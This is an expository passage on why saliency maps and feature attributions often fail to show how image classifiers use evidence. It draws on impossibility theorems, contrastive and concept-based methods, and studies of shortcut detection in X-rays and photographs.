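Even a stable and faithful saliency map may show only where the evidence was in an image, not how the network used it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two nearly identical maps of the same photograph of a dog, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The husky map therefore can't explain why the classifier would choose a dog over a musical instrument.

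Rudin also criticises papers for showing only the map for the correct class. A heatmap on the dog looks convincing beside the label "Siberian husky", but readers would trust it less if they also saw the same image's map for the class "flute". The maps for every class could be identical even if the classifier were always wrong.

Rudin attributes the similarity to saliency maps' tendency to highlight edges. Only some methods, such as guided backpropagation, have this fault, and comparing classes directly can reduce the similarity. But a map without this fault would still not show how the network used the highlighted region. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), gives the example of a heatmap that marks the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat. The network may have used the bump's height, its shape,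 or the QT interval, which ends with the T-wave.

### Two rules with the same map

Suppose two classifiers score a picture of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, where a black pixel has the value 0 and a white pixel has the value 1. One classifier multiplies the two values and the other averages them. If both pixels are white, both classifiers give a score of 1. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each pixel 1/2 for the product, as in the earlier comparison of baselines. The average gets the same map because its gradient with respect to each pixel is 1/2 all along the path.

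| Rule | Score at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients | Score with one pixel black |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 |

When a map attributes half of the score to each pixel, removing one pixel halves the score if the classifier averages them, but reduces it to 0 if the classifier multiplies them. If the pixels stood for a hospital's marker and a shadow on the lung, the classifier that multiplies would need both to diagnose a disease, while the one that averages would count each as separate evidence. The map doesn't show which of these the classifier does, so a reader can't infer from it how removing the marker would change the score.

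Occlusion can distinguish these two rules, because it gives each pixel 1 for the product and 1/2 for the average. But it can't distinguish max(x₁, x₂) from a score that ignores the picture, because it gives both pixels 0 in each case.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a limit on what can be inferred from any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Such methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The paper treats reading a map as choosing between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether or not brightening a pixel slightly would raise the score. If the model can come from a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, no rule for choosing between such hypotheses from the attributions is guaranteed to do better than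 guessing.

A picture with a single pixel shows how this can happen. Network A gives a score equal to the pixel's brightness, x. Network B gives 3x up to a brightness of 0.25 and 1 − x above that. The pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is black.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Score at the picture | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attribution under any complete method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
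| Score after brightening the pixel to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 0.5 in both cases, because the single pixel must account for the whole change in score. A reader who takes a positive attribution to mean that a brighter pixel would raise the score is right about network A and wrong about network B. The opposite rule is wrong about A instead. No rule based on the attribution can beat a coin toss on both networks.

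The same thing can happen in larger pictures. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each pixel, integrated gradients treats each term as a one-pixel network, so any term could behave like A or B.

The theorems require a class of models rich enough to contain pairs like this, which agree at the picture and the baseline but behave differently near the picture. Linear models don't meet this condition, because dividing a pixel's attribution by the pixel's change from the baseline gives its weight, which predicts the effect of any change to it. The theorems therefore apply to the complicated models that people most want to explain, but not to simple models that they could understand without attributions.

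The theorem concerns the worst case, so maps of trained networks may still be useful. In the deletion tests on breast scans, some maps ranked patches much better than a random order did. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested trained networks, complete and linear methods often did little or no better than guessing. The tasks included recourse (finding a change that would lead to a different decision) and identifying features that the model's output doesn't depend on.

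The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for network A and −1 for network B, which correctly predicts the effect of a slight brightening. It is less reliable for larger changes, as the rippled score in the previous section showed.

A more general solution is to test the model directly on altered inputs. Running networks A and B once more, with the pixel made brighter, settles the question that their attributions could not. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then evaluating the model repeatedly in this way, which can outperform more complex attribution methods.

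The number of classifier runs needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. Suppose someone wants to know how often random changes to a hospital's marker alter the diagnosis. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 740 runs are enough to estimate this share to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Estimating it to within one point takes about 18,400. Integrated gradients needs far fewer runs to produce a map, but the map does not show how often the diagnosis would change.

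Direct testing requires the user to choose realistic changes, since the effect of removing a marker depends on what replaces it. The user must also already suspect the marker. A saliency map can suggest which region to test, even when the map alone can't establish how that region affects the classifier's output.

### From the network to the data

Some readers want to learn from a map what distinguishes the classes in the world, such as the signs of a disease. This requires a further inference, which can fail even if the map accurately shows what the network uses.

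*Explainable AI needs formalization* lists integrated gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label. Suppose pixel a contains a sign of disease plus the brightness of the lighting, and pixel b contains only the lighting. A good classifier computes a − b, which cancels the lighting. If the sign is 0.5 and the lighting 0.3, then a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, and integrated gradients from a black baseline gives them 0.8 and −0.3. The attribution of b is correct because the network uses b, but a doctor would be wrong to conclude that a dark pixel b is a sign of disease.

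*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. Complete here means that the ranking decides between every pair of features, which is different from the completeness axiom. If two pixels are equal in every training picture, one network may learn to use only the left pixel and another only the right, with the same accuracy. A faithful ranking would put a different pixel first for each network, so it would change if retraining produced the other network. A ranking that stayed the same would have to be wrong about one network or leave the two pixels tied.

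This may partly explain the results of *Signal or noise?*, which compared networks trained on the same heart recordings from different random starting points. All performed well, but the average correlation between their maps was only 0.52. Even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the recording, it was 0.57. The study cites the implementation invariance axiom, under which equivalent networks should get the same map. But networks that perform equally well don't necessarily compute the same function, so each map could be accurate for its own network. A map from one trained network is therefore weak evidence about which features matter in general.

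### What every class score has in common

Maps of class scores have a further ambiguity, because the scores contain something that the probabilities do not. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, pointed out that adding the same function of the picture, g(x), to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Softmax turns the scores S₁, S₂, … into

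exp(S_c + g) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ + g) = exp(g) × exp(S_c) / [exp(g) × Σₖ exp(Sₖ)] = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The factor exp(g) cancels for any g, but the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g. Anyone who can choose g can therefore give a score any gradient map without changing the model's predictions.

For example, suppose a network classifies two-pixel images as "dog" or "cat". Pixel a is on the animal's face and pixel b is on the wall behind it. The network scores "dog" as 2a and "cat" as a, so the wall has no effect. A second network adds 5b to both scores. The table gives the gradients with respect to a and b when both pixels are white.

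| Explained output | Original network | Network with 5b added to both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "dog" | 2, 0 | 2, 5 |
| Score for "dog" minus score for "cat" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Logarithm of the probability of "dog" | 0.27, 0 | 0.27, 0 |

Both networks give "dog" a probability of 0.73, and their probabilities also match on all other pictures. Yet a map of the second network's dog score would mark the wall as the most important part of the picture. The attribution method is correct, because the wall does raise that score. But the wall raises the cat score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice between dog and cat.

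Explaining the difference between two scores removes the problem, since (S_dog + g) − (S_cat + g) = S_dog − S_cat. The logarithm of the probability also works:

log p_c = S_c − log Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

The log of the softmax probability for class c is log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k), where S_k is the score for class k. Adding the same term g to every score raises both terms on the right by g, so log p_c doesn't change. The gradient of log p_c is the gradient of S_c minus the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the class scores. A map of log p_c therefore leaves out anything that contributes equally to every class score.

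The same formula suggests one reason maps for different classes can look alike. Each class score is the sum of log p_c, which is specific to the class, and log Σₖ exp(Sₖ), which is the same for every class. If changing the pixels affects the shared term much more than log p_c, the gradient maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" will be similar even though the network easily distinguishes the two classes.

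Since g could be anything, it is surprising that gradient maps of ordinary networks make sense at all. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the scores also incidentally capture how typical a picture is of each class in the training data. When they trained networks to capture this better, the gradient maps became more structured and did better in their tests. They also recommend that deletion tests measure the fall in probability or accuracy rather than in the class score, which includes the shared term.

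The effect can be large in realistic networks. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a network's last layer that gave the same probabilities for every picture. They combined pictures of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive attributions for a class fell on the picture of that class. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the share was 65.7 per cent for one version and 11.9 per cent for the other.

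They then trained the last layer with binary cross-entropy instead of the usual loss, which depends only on the softmax probabilities and so can't correct a term shared by all classes. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and penalises a high score for any wrong class. For a network pretrained with the DINO method, this change raised the share from 52 to 92 per cent. Integrated gradients also improved, but Grad-CAM improved consistently only for networks with a special design.

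The two training methods produce networks that output different probabilities, so some of the gain may come from the networks using different evidence. The pair of equivalent last layers is a clearer demonstration, because their maps differ even though their predictions are identical.

Integrated gradients avoids the problem if it explains a probability, as it did in its original form. Grad-CAM doesn't, because it explains the class score. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) generally favours explaining probabilities, but makes an exception for methods like Grad-CAM because the gradient of a probability nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.999, the gradient of the probability is only about a thousandth of the gradient of the score difference, which doesn't vanish in this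 way.

### Explaining one class against another

Contrastive maps address Rudin's objection through this kind of comparison. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to the question "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the predicted class and Q is another class.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, applied the idea to similar species of bird. The blue grosbeak and the grandala both have blue bodies and differ mainly in the colour of their wings. Ordinary class activation maps of a blue grosbeak were almost the same for both species, because the blue body raises both scores. Finer-CAM computes the gradients of

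S_target − γ × S_similar

The coefficient γ sets the strength of the comparison, and the rest of the procedure is the same as in Grad-CAM. The resulting map highlighted the wings.

The measured gains were smaller than the pictures suggest. Zhang and colleagues hid the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest attributions and measured how much more the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. The difference rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM on a dataset of 525 bird species, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on photographs of cars. They set γ to 0.6 by default, which keeps some of the object's outline in the map. At that setting, 40 per cent of any function shared by all the scores remains, and the function cancels completely only when γ is 1.

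Another version explains the probability, which compares the class with all the others, weighted by how likely they are. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge, 2025) repeated an earlier study of this version, using a VGG-16 network for bird species and pictures for which the second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. The ordinary maps for the top two classes were similar, while the contrastive maps were almost complementary. This follows mathematically, because if two classes share nearly all the probability, whatever raises one must lower the other. The contrast between the maps therefore isn't evidence that the contrastive maps are faithful.

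A more informative test blurred everything in each picture except the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for a class, then measured that class's share of the top two classes' combined probability.

| Class that the map explains | Whole picture | Ordinary map's regions only | Contrastive map's regions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Second most likely class | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |

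With the contrastive map, the network usually changed its answer to the class the map explained. The test somewhat favours contrastive maps, because it measures the balance between two classes and the ordinary map explains the score of only one. But that balance is what someone investigating a mistake wants to understand. Eriksson and colleagues closely matched the original study's numbers but could not fully reproduce the look of its heatmaps.

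Contrastive maps therefore answer the part of Rudin's objection about identical maps. But they are designed to show only differences between classes, so if grass raises the scores for "dog" and "cat" equally, a dog-versus-cat map won't show it, even if the network would have predicted "car" without the grass. A map that highlights a wing still doesn't show whether the network used the wing's colour, pattern or shape.

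### Adding concepts to locations

Concept-based methods try to show what the model responded to in a region by linking it to concepts such as "yellow" or "feather". *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) illustrates the need for this with bird images. Heatmaps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so a user can only guess which colour or shape mattered.

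Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, combine a concept's name, its region and its contribution. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a small side network on the classifier's feature maps to imitate CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.
2. Compare the side network's output with CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of yellow". The similarity is the concept's score.
3. Apply Grad-CAM to the concept's score instead of the class score, to find the concept's region.
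4. Replace the features that matter most to the concept with an average value, one at a time, and measure how far the class probability falls. This is the concept's contribution.

In one example, a ResNet-50 misclassified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. According to the method, "yellow" counted strongly against "indigo bunting". When Kuroki and Yamasaki masked the yellow regions, the network gave the correct answer. An ordinary heatmap could have marked the same regions but would not have shown that their colour was the likely reason for the error.

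The masking test is better evidence here than the concept map. The researchers scored regions against hand-drawn outlines, where 0 is random and 1 is ideal, and counted scores above 0.5 as correct. Even with the best of four candidate maps for each concept, CE-FAM was correct only 24.7 per cent of the time, compared with 19.9 per cent for an older method. For colours, the figures were 11.4 per cent for CE-FAM and 27.0 per cent for the older method. There are no correct answers against which to check the contributions. Kuroki and Yamasaki also acknowledge that the explanation depends on which concepts the user lists and how well CLIP recognises them.

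A network can also use a region where a concept is visible without basing its prediction on that concept. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on an aircraft classifier using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features. These features often correspond to recognisable patterns. Blurring the regions where selected features were active weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random regions did. Suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and never changed the final prediction, so no single feature explained why the regions mattered.

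In a transformer, the location of a feature can be misleading too. According to *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025), the patches where a feature is active aren't necessarily the ones that activated it, because attention mixes information between patches. The paper uses methods such as integrated gradients to trace each feature back to the patches that caused it, so the concept's map depends on the attribution method and the choices made in applying it.

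Looking plausible is poor evidence that a concept-based explanation is faithful, as it is for a heatmap. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, proposed that any measure of faithfulness should score an explanation built from random concepts lower than one built from real concepts. Earlier measures failed this test, and under a measure that passed, many visually compelling methods turned out not to be faithful. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), which audits concept explanations of medical images, found that faithfulness also varied from concept to concept and recommends checking each one separately. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, present a method that learns the concepts for each class automatically and maps where they appear, and they report better faithfulness than existing methods.

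Another approach is to build a classifier that computes its scores from concepts. In *FaCT* (2025), each class score is an exact sum of contributions from concepts, and each concept can be traced back to the pixels. This removes the doubt about whether the model uses those concepts, but the approach can't explain an existing model.

In *FaCT*, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the model's output, but they don't show what the output would be without one of the concepts, because the weights depend on the picture. The product x₁ × x₂ can also be written as such a sum, (x₂/2) × x₁ + (x₁/2) × x₂. At (1, 1), each contribution is 1/2, the same as for the average (x₁ + x₂)/2, yet setting x₁ to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the average only to 1/2. Concepts are easier to understand than pixels, but a list of their contributions doesn't show how the model combines them.

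*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) examines how concepts combine by looking for minimal sets of concepts that guarantee the prediction as long as they stay unchanged. Suppose the product and the average each give a "yes" when the score is above 0.4. For the product, the only such set contains both inputs. For the average, either input is enough by itself, so each forms its own set. These explanations therefore distinguish the two rules, which integrated gradients could not do.

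Checking all combinations is difficult because their number doubles with each added concept and exceeds a million for 20 concepts. The paper reduces each check to a single run of the model by assuming that adding a concept never changes the prediction. The indigo bunting shows how this assumption can fail. The network recognised the bird when the yellow regions were masked, but classified it as a goldfinch when they were restored.

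## Whether maps help people find errors and shortcuts

Even a saliency map that leaves out most of a model's reasoning can help someone notice that the model relies on the wrong part of the picture. Researchers often call such a model a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans had learned to read the questioner's face and couldn't answer when he couldn't see it.

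### Tags on horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses accurately.

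The researchers made maps for the deep network and the Fisher vector classifier with layer-wise relevance propagation, not with integrated gradients or Grad-CAM. The deep network's map marked the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner, where a small tag named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that it was typical of that class.

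Two experiments then confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier used the tag. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened that classifier's evidence for a horse but had almost no effect on the deep network. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had a shortcut of its own, which the researchers missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program pads the others at the borders. The padding on photographs of aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

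Lapuschkin and colleagues found this shortcut with spectral relevance analysis, which computes maps for many pictures and automatically groups similar maps for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photographs, it produced four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright photographs, and tags on wide ones. The tag forms two groups because the method sorts maps by where the attributions fall, not by what the model detected there. A tag whose position varied between pictures might not form a group at all.

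Explaining what a saliency map shows can take much more work. In one study of a network that plays an Atari pinball game, the maps highlighted the high-scoring switches but not the flippers. The researchers had to watch the games to learn that this was because the network was nudging the virtual table to make the ball roll over a switch repeatedly.

### Markers on COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way to find out what they learned. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital, and the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label.

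DeGrave and colleagues found the first sign of a problem without using maps, when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The drop remained when they tried simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it.

They then used expected gradients, the version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, with COVID-negative training images as the baselines. These baselines suit the question because the map then compares an X-ray with images the network had learned to call negative. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm.

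DeGrave and colleagues say they chose their method because path methods are guaranteed to give importance to important pixels. This claim is too strong, as the example of the minimum of two inputs showed. But their conclusions don't depend on the guarantee, because they tested the marked regions directly.

In one test, researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. In a second test, they moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive ones.

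| Change to the X-ray | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray gets the negative one's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray gets the positive one's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative X-ray has its shoulders moved up | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

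The last two columns are calculated from the log odds and p-values in the paper. These figures are for individual examples, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis. But the results for the random patches make it very unlikely that the networks were merely reacting to an edited image.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look positive and one to do the reverse. The generators changed the lungs, the markers and the image borders, and the classifiers usually assigned the altered X-rays to the new class. This shows which differences the classifiers could have used, but not how much each one mattered, because the generators changed several at once.

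Better results at another hospital would not have shown that the networks weren't using shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both the training hospitals and the new one, a network can use it as a shortcut and still perform well at the new hospital.

### Faults planted on purpose

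Published cases of maps exposing a shortcut don't show how often maps miss one, because researchers rarely learn about the shortcuts they missed. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults themselves, so they knew what a good map should reveal.

Researchers trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with every bird pasted onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then labelled 97 per cent of empty backgrounds as the animal they had been paired with, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. Structural similarity to this ideal was 0.70 for integrated gradients, 0.62 for plain gradients and close to zero for random maps, and the researchers concluded that the methods could reveal this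 fault.

In a second comparison, they weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the background without the animal. All the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This is weaker evidence, because a method that only traced edges would mark the same bamboo stems with or without the dog, and guided backpropagation scored 0.82.

The maps were less useful for other faults:

- **Wrong labels.** After the researchers flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, the map of a mislabelled picture looked much like the map from a network that had learned the correct label. Similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.
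- **Unfamiliar pictures.** For images of clothing, integrated gradients gave visually similar maps for a network trained on clothing and one trained on digits (0.69), although the rankings of the pixels were unrelated (−0.003).

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the predicted breeds and the maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The median ratings were:

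| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, testers gave the same median rating to the sound model and the one that relied on the background. Whichever method they saw, most testers noticed that the background model's maps marked an unexpected part of the picture, but many were unsure what to conclude and some still recommended the model. They rejected the model with wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that it named the wrong breeds.

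Shortcuts are dangerous partly because the predictions look right, so people can't find them by looking for wrong labels. The researchers also warn that dog breeds may be an unusually easy case. People who can't judge the labels themselves, such as those looking at an unfamiliar medical scan, might pay more attention to the maps.

### Shortcuts that the user does not know about

The testers could at least see the suspicious background in every picture. In a real audit, the available images may not contain the shortcut. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

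To check that a network relied on the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had put in other classes and measured the fraction that switched to the class with the signal. If 180 of 200 images switched, the score would be 0.9. They called a network faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

When the test image contained the tag, the maps of faulty networks marked it, but the maps of normal networks often did too. The table shows how closely the maps resembled an ideal map with all the credit on the tag.

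| Images | Method | Faulty network | Normal network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
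| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, integrated gradients scored almost the same whether or not the network relied on the tag, and plain gradients scored higher for the network that did not rely on it. Guided backpropagation marked the tag most strongly in faulty networks, but it also gave the most false alarms, as expected, because it traces edges.

Some of these alarms may be partly correct. A network counts as normal if the tag rarely changes its label, but the tag could still shift its scores a little, and a map might correctly show that. Even so, a user who sees a bright patch on the tag can't tell a slight influence from a decisive one.

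The researchers also compared maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate a user who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the fault. For integrated gradients, the similarity between the two networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. But a user normally has no normal network to compare with the faulty one. The study of heart recordings also found that two normal networks trained from different starting points can have quite different maps, so a difference alone wouldn't indicate a fault.

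*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting shortcuts unknown to the user. It proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task. The two positions are easier to reconcile if maps contain traces of a fault that a statistical comparison can detect but a person looking at a heatmap can't.

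The blurred background was hard to detect even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap can mark a background, but it can't show that the blur, not the scenery, matters. Many real shortcuts are like this. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, which can affect the whole image.

Testing the dataset directly can work better for such shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each check for one kind of shortcut in a set of chest X-rays. If a network can tell the COVID-positive images from the negative ones, its shortcut is present. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

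### What people did when nobody warned them

The 2022 study also included an experiment in which 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine learning model, and only some were told in advance about possible shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues tested SmoothGrad maps, a method that lists the most influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on concepts that the user names. A control group saw only the predictions.

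| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the faulty model. The maps may have helped a little, since people who saw them gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, while the control group's median was 4 for both. But a 3 means undecided, which isn't enough to keep a faulty model out of a hospital.

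The warning didn't change the median rating from people who saw maps. Only the group shown concept explanations moved to rejecting the faulty model. A concept method gives the user a number for "tag" instead of a coloured patch to interpret, but the user must first think to ask about tags.

Using a map to check whether a network relies on a tag also requires knowing about the tag and the class it predicts. Adebayo and colleagues explain in their advice to practitioners that the image must contain the tag and the map must be for that class. Suppose a tag makes a network more likely to call a hand "pre-puberty". Someone who looks only at untagged hands will never see the tag marked, and someone who looks at a tagged hand but asks for the map of another class may not see it marked either.

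### Maps and radiologists' outlines

On medical images, users can also mistake an inaccurate map for a sign of a bad model. A benchmark built on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, indicates how common inaccurate maps are. It covers ten kinds of finding and seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients and occlusion. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others drew a second set that serves as the human standard.

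Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally came closest to the reference outlines, but it did much worse than the radiologists. Its overlap with the reference was 24.0 per cent lower than theirs on average, and its hottest point fell inside the outline 29.4 per cent less often. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76.2 per cent for overlap and 65.9 per cent for the hottest point. Grad-CAM had better overlap than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

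Overlap was better for larger findings and worse for long or irregular ones, as expected from Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Accurate classification didn't ensure an accurate map. The network recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), but the map's hottest point was on the device only 35.5 per cent of the time.

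Like other comparisons of maps with outlines, these figures can't show whether the mismatch comes from the network or from Grad-CAM, although Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is an unlikely cause in a DenseNet. Either way, Grad-CAM often misses small lung lesions, so a map that misses one is weak evidence of a shortcut.

### Doctors' accuracy and confidence

Maps could also help doctors catch a model's mistakes on individual patients. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) tested this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors grade on a five-level scale. Nine ophthalmologists each read 1,804 retinal images. For each image, they had either no assistance, the model's grades, or the grades with an integrated gradients map. Three retina specialists set the correct answers.

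For patients with the disease, accuracy was:

| Reader | Correct grade |
|---|---|
| Doctors without assistance | 47.5% |
| Model alone | 57.5% |
| Doctors with the model's grades | 56.9% |
| Doctors with grades and map | 61.5% |

Two thirds of the doctors' improvement came from the grades alone. The map added 4.6 percentage points, but each of the doctors' figures has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. Taly and colleagues report that the map gave no extra benefit in most cases, but that it helped when the model was uncertain, when the image was poor, or when the patient had advanced disease with features that doctors often overlook, such as scars from laser treatment.

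The map added even less to the decision that matters most in screening, which is whether a patient has at least moderate disease. The figures were 79 per cent without assistance, 88 per cent with grades and 89 per cent with grades and the map, according to a summary by Ophthalmology 360.

*Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, a review, notes that accuracy fell with assistance for patients without retinopathy. Most people screened are healthy, so a small loss of accuracy among them can outweigh a larger gain among people with the disease. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a gain of 4.6 percentage points among them means about five more correct grades, while a loss of one point among the other 900 means nine more errors.

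Doctors became more confident with assistance. According to the review, their confidence rose most when they saw both grades and maps, even though the maps usually made them no more accurate than the grades alone. Greater confidence is useful only if people are also right more often or better at recognizing when they are wrong. People can even trust a less accurate network more, as did the graduate students who preferred the maps of adversarially trained networks to those of a more accurate one.

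The retinopathy study measured how well doctors graded eyes, not how well they found faults in the model. A map that points a doctor to a missed scar can help even if the model never used the scar, because the doctor can examine it. Someone auditing the model can't check a map this way, because the eye image doesn't show what the model used.

Adebayo and colleagues cite two other user studies in which maps helped modestly at best. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, layer-wise relevance propagation improved people's understanding of a classifier but was of limited use for predicting its answers on new images. In a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, maps were no more effective on image tasks than showing people the most similar training images.

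### Suspecting, confirming and ruling out a shortcut

The evidence supports using maps to identify possible shortcuts, provided the shortcut is visible, stays in one place and appears in the images that people inspect. The horse tag met these conditions. About a fifth of the horse photographs had one, so someone viewing maps of 20 random horse photographs would have had a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one tag. If only 1 per cent of photographs had a tag, someone viewing 50 random maps would still have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none. An attacker's trigger might not appear in any of the user's images.

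A map alone can't confirm a suspicion, because maps often marked the tag even when the network didn't use it. Editing the image gives much better evidence, especially with a control such as DeGrave and colleagues' random patches. Editing is also the only one of these steps that is necessary. Someone who already suspects the hospital markers, perhaps from knowing how the dataset was assembled, can swap them without computing a map.

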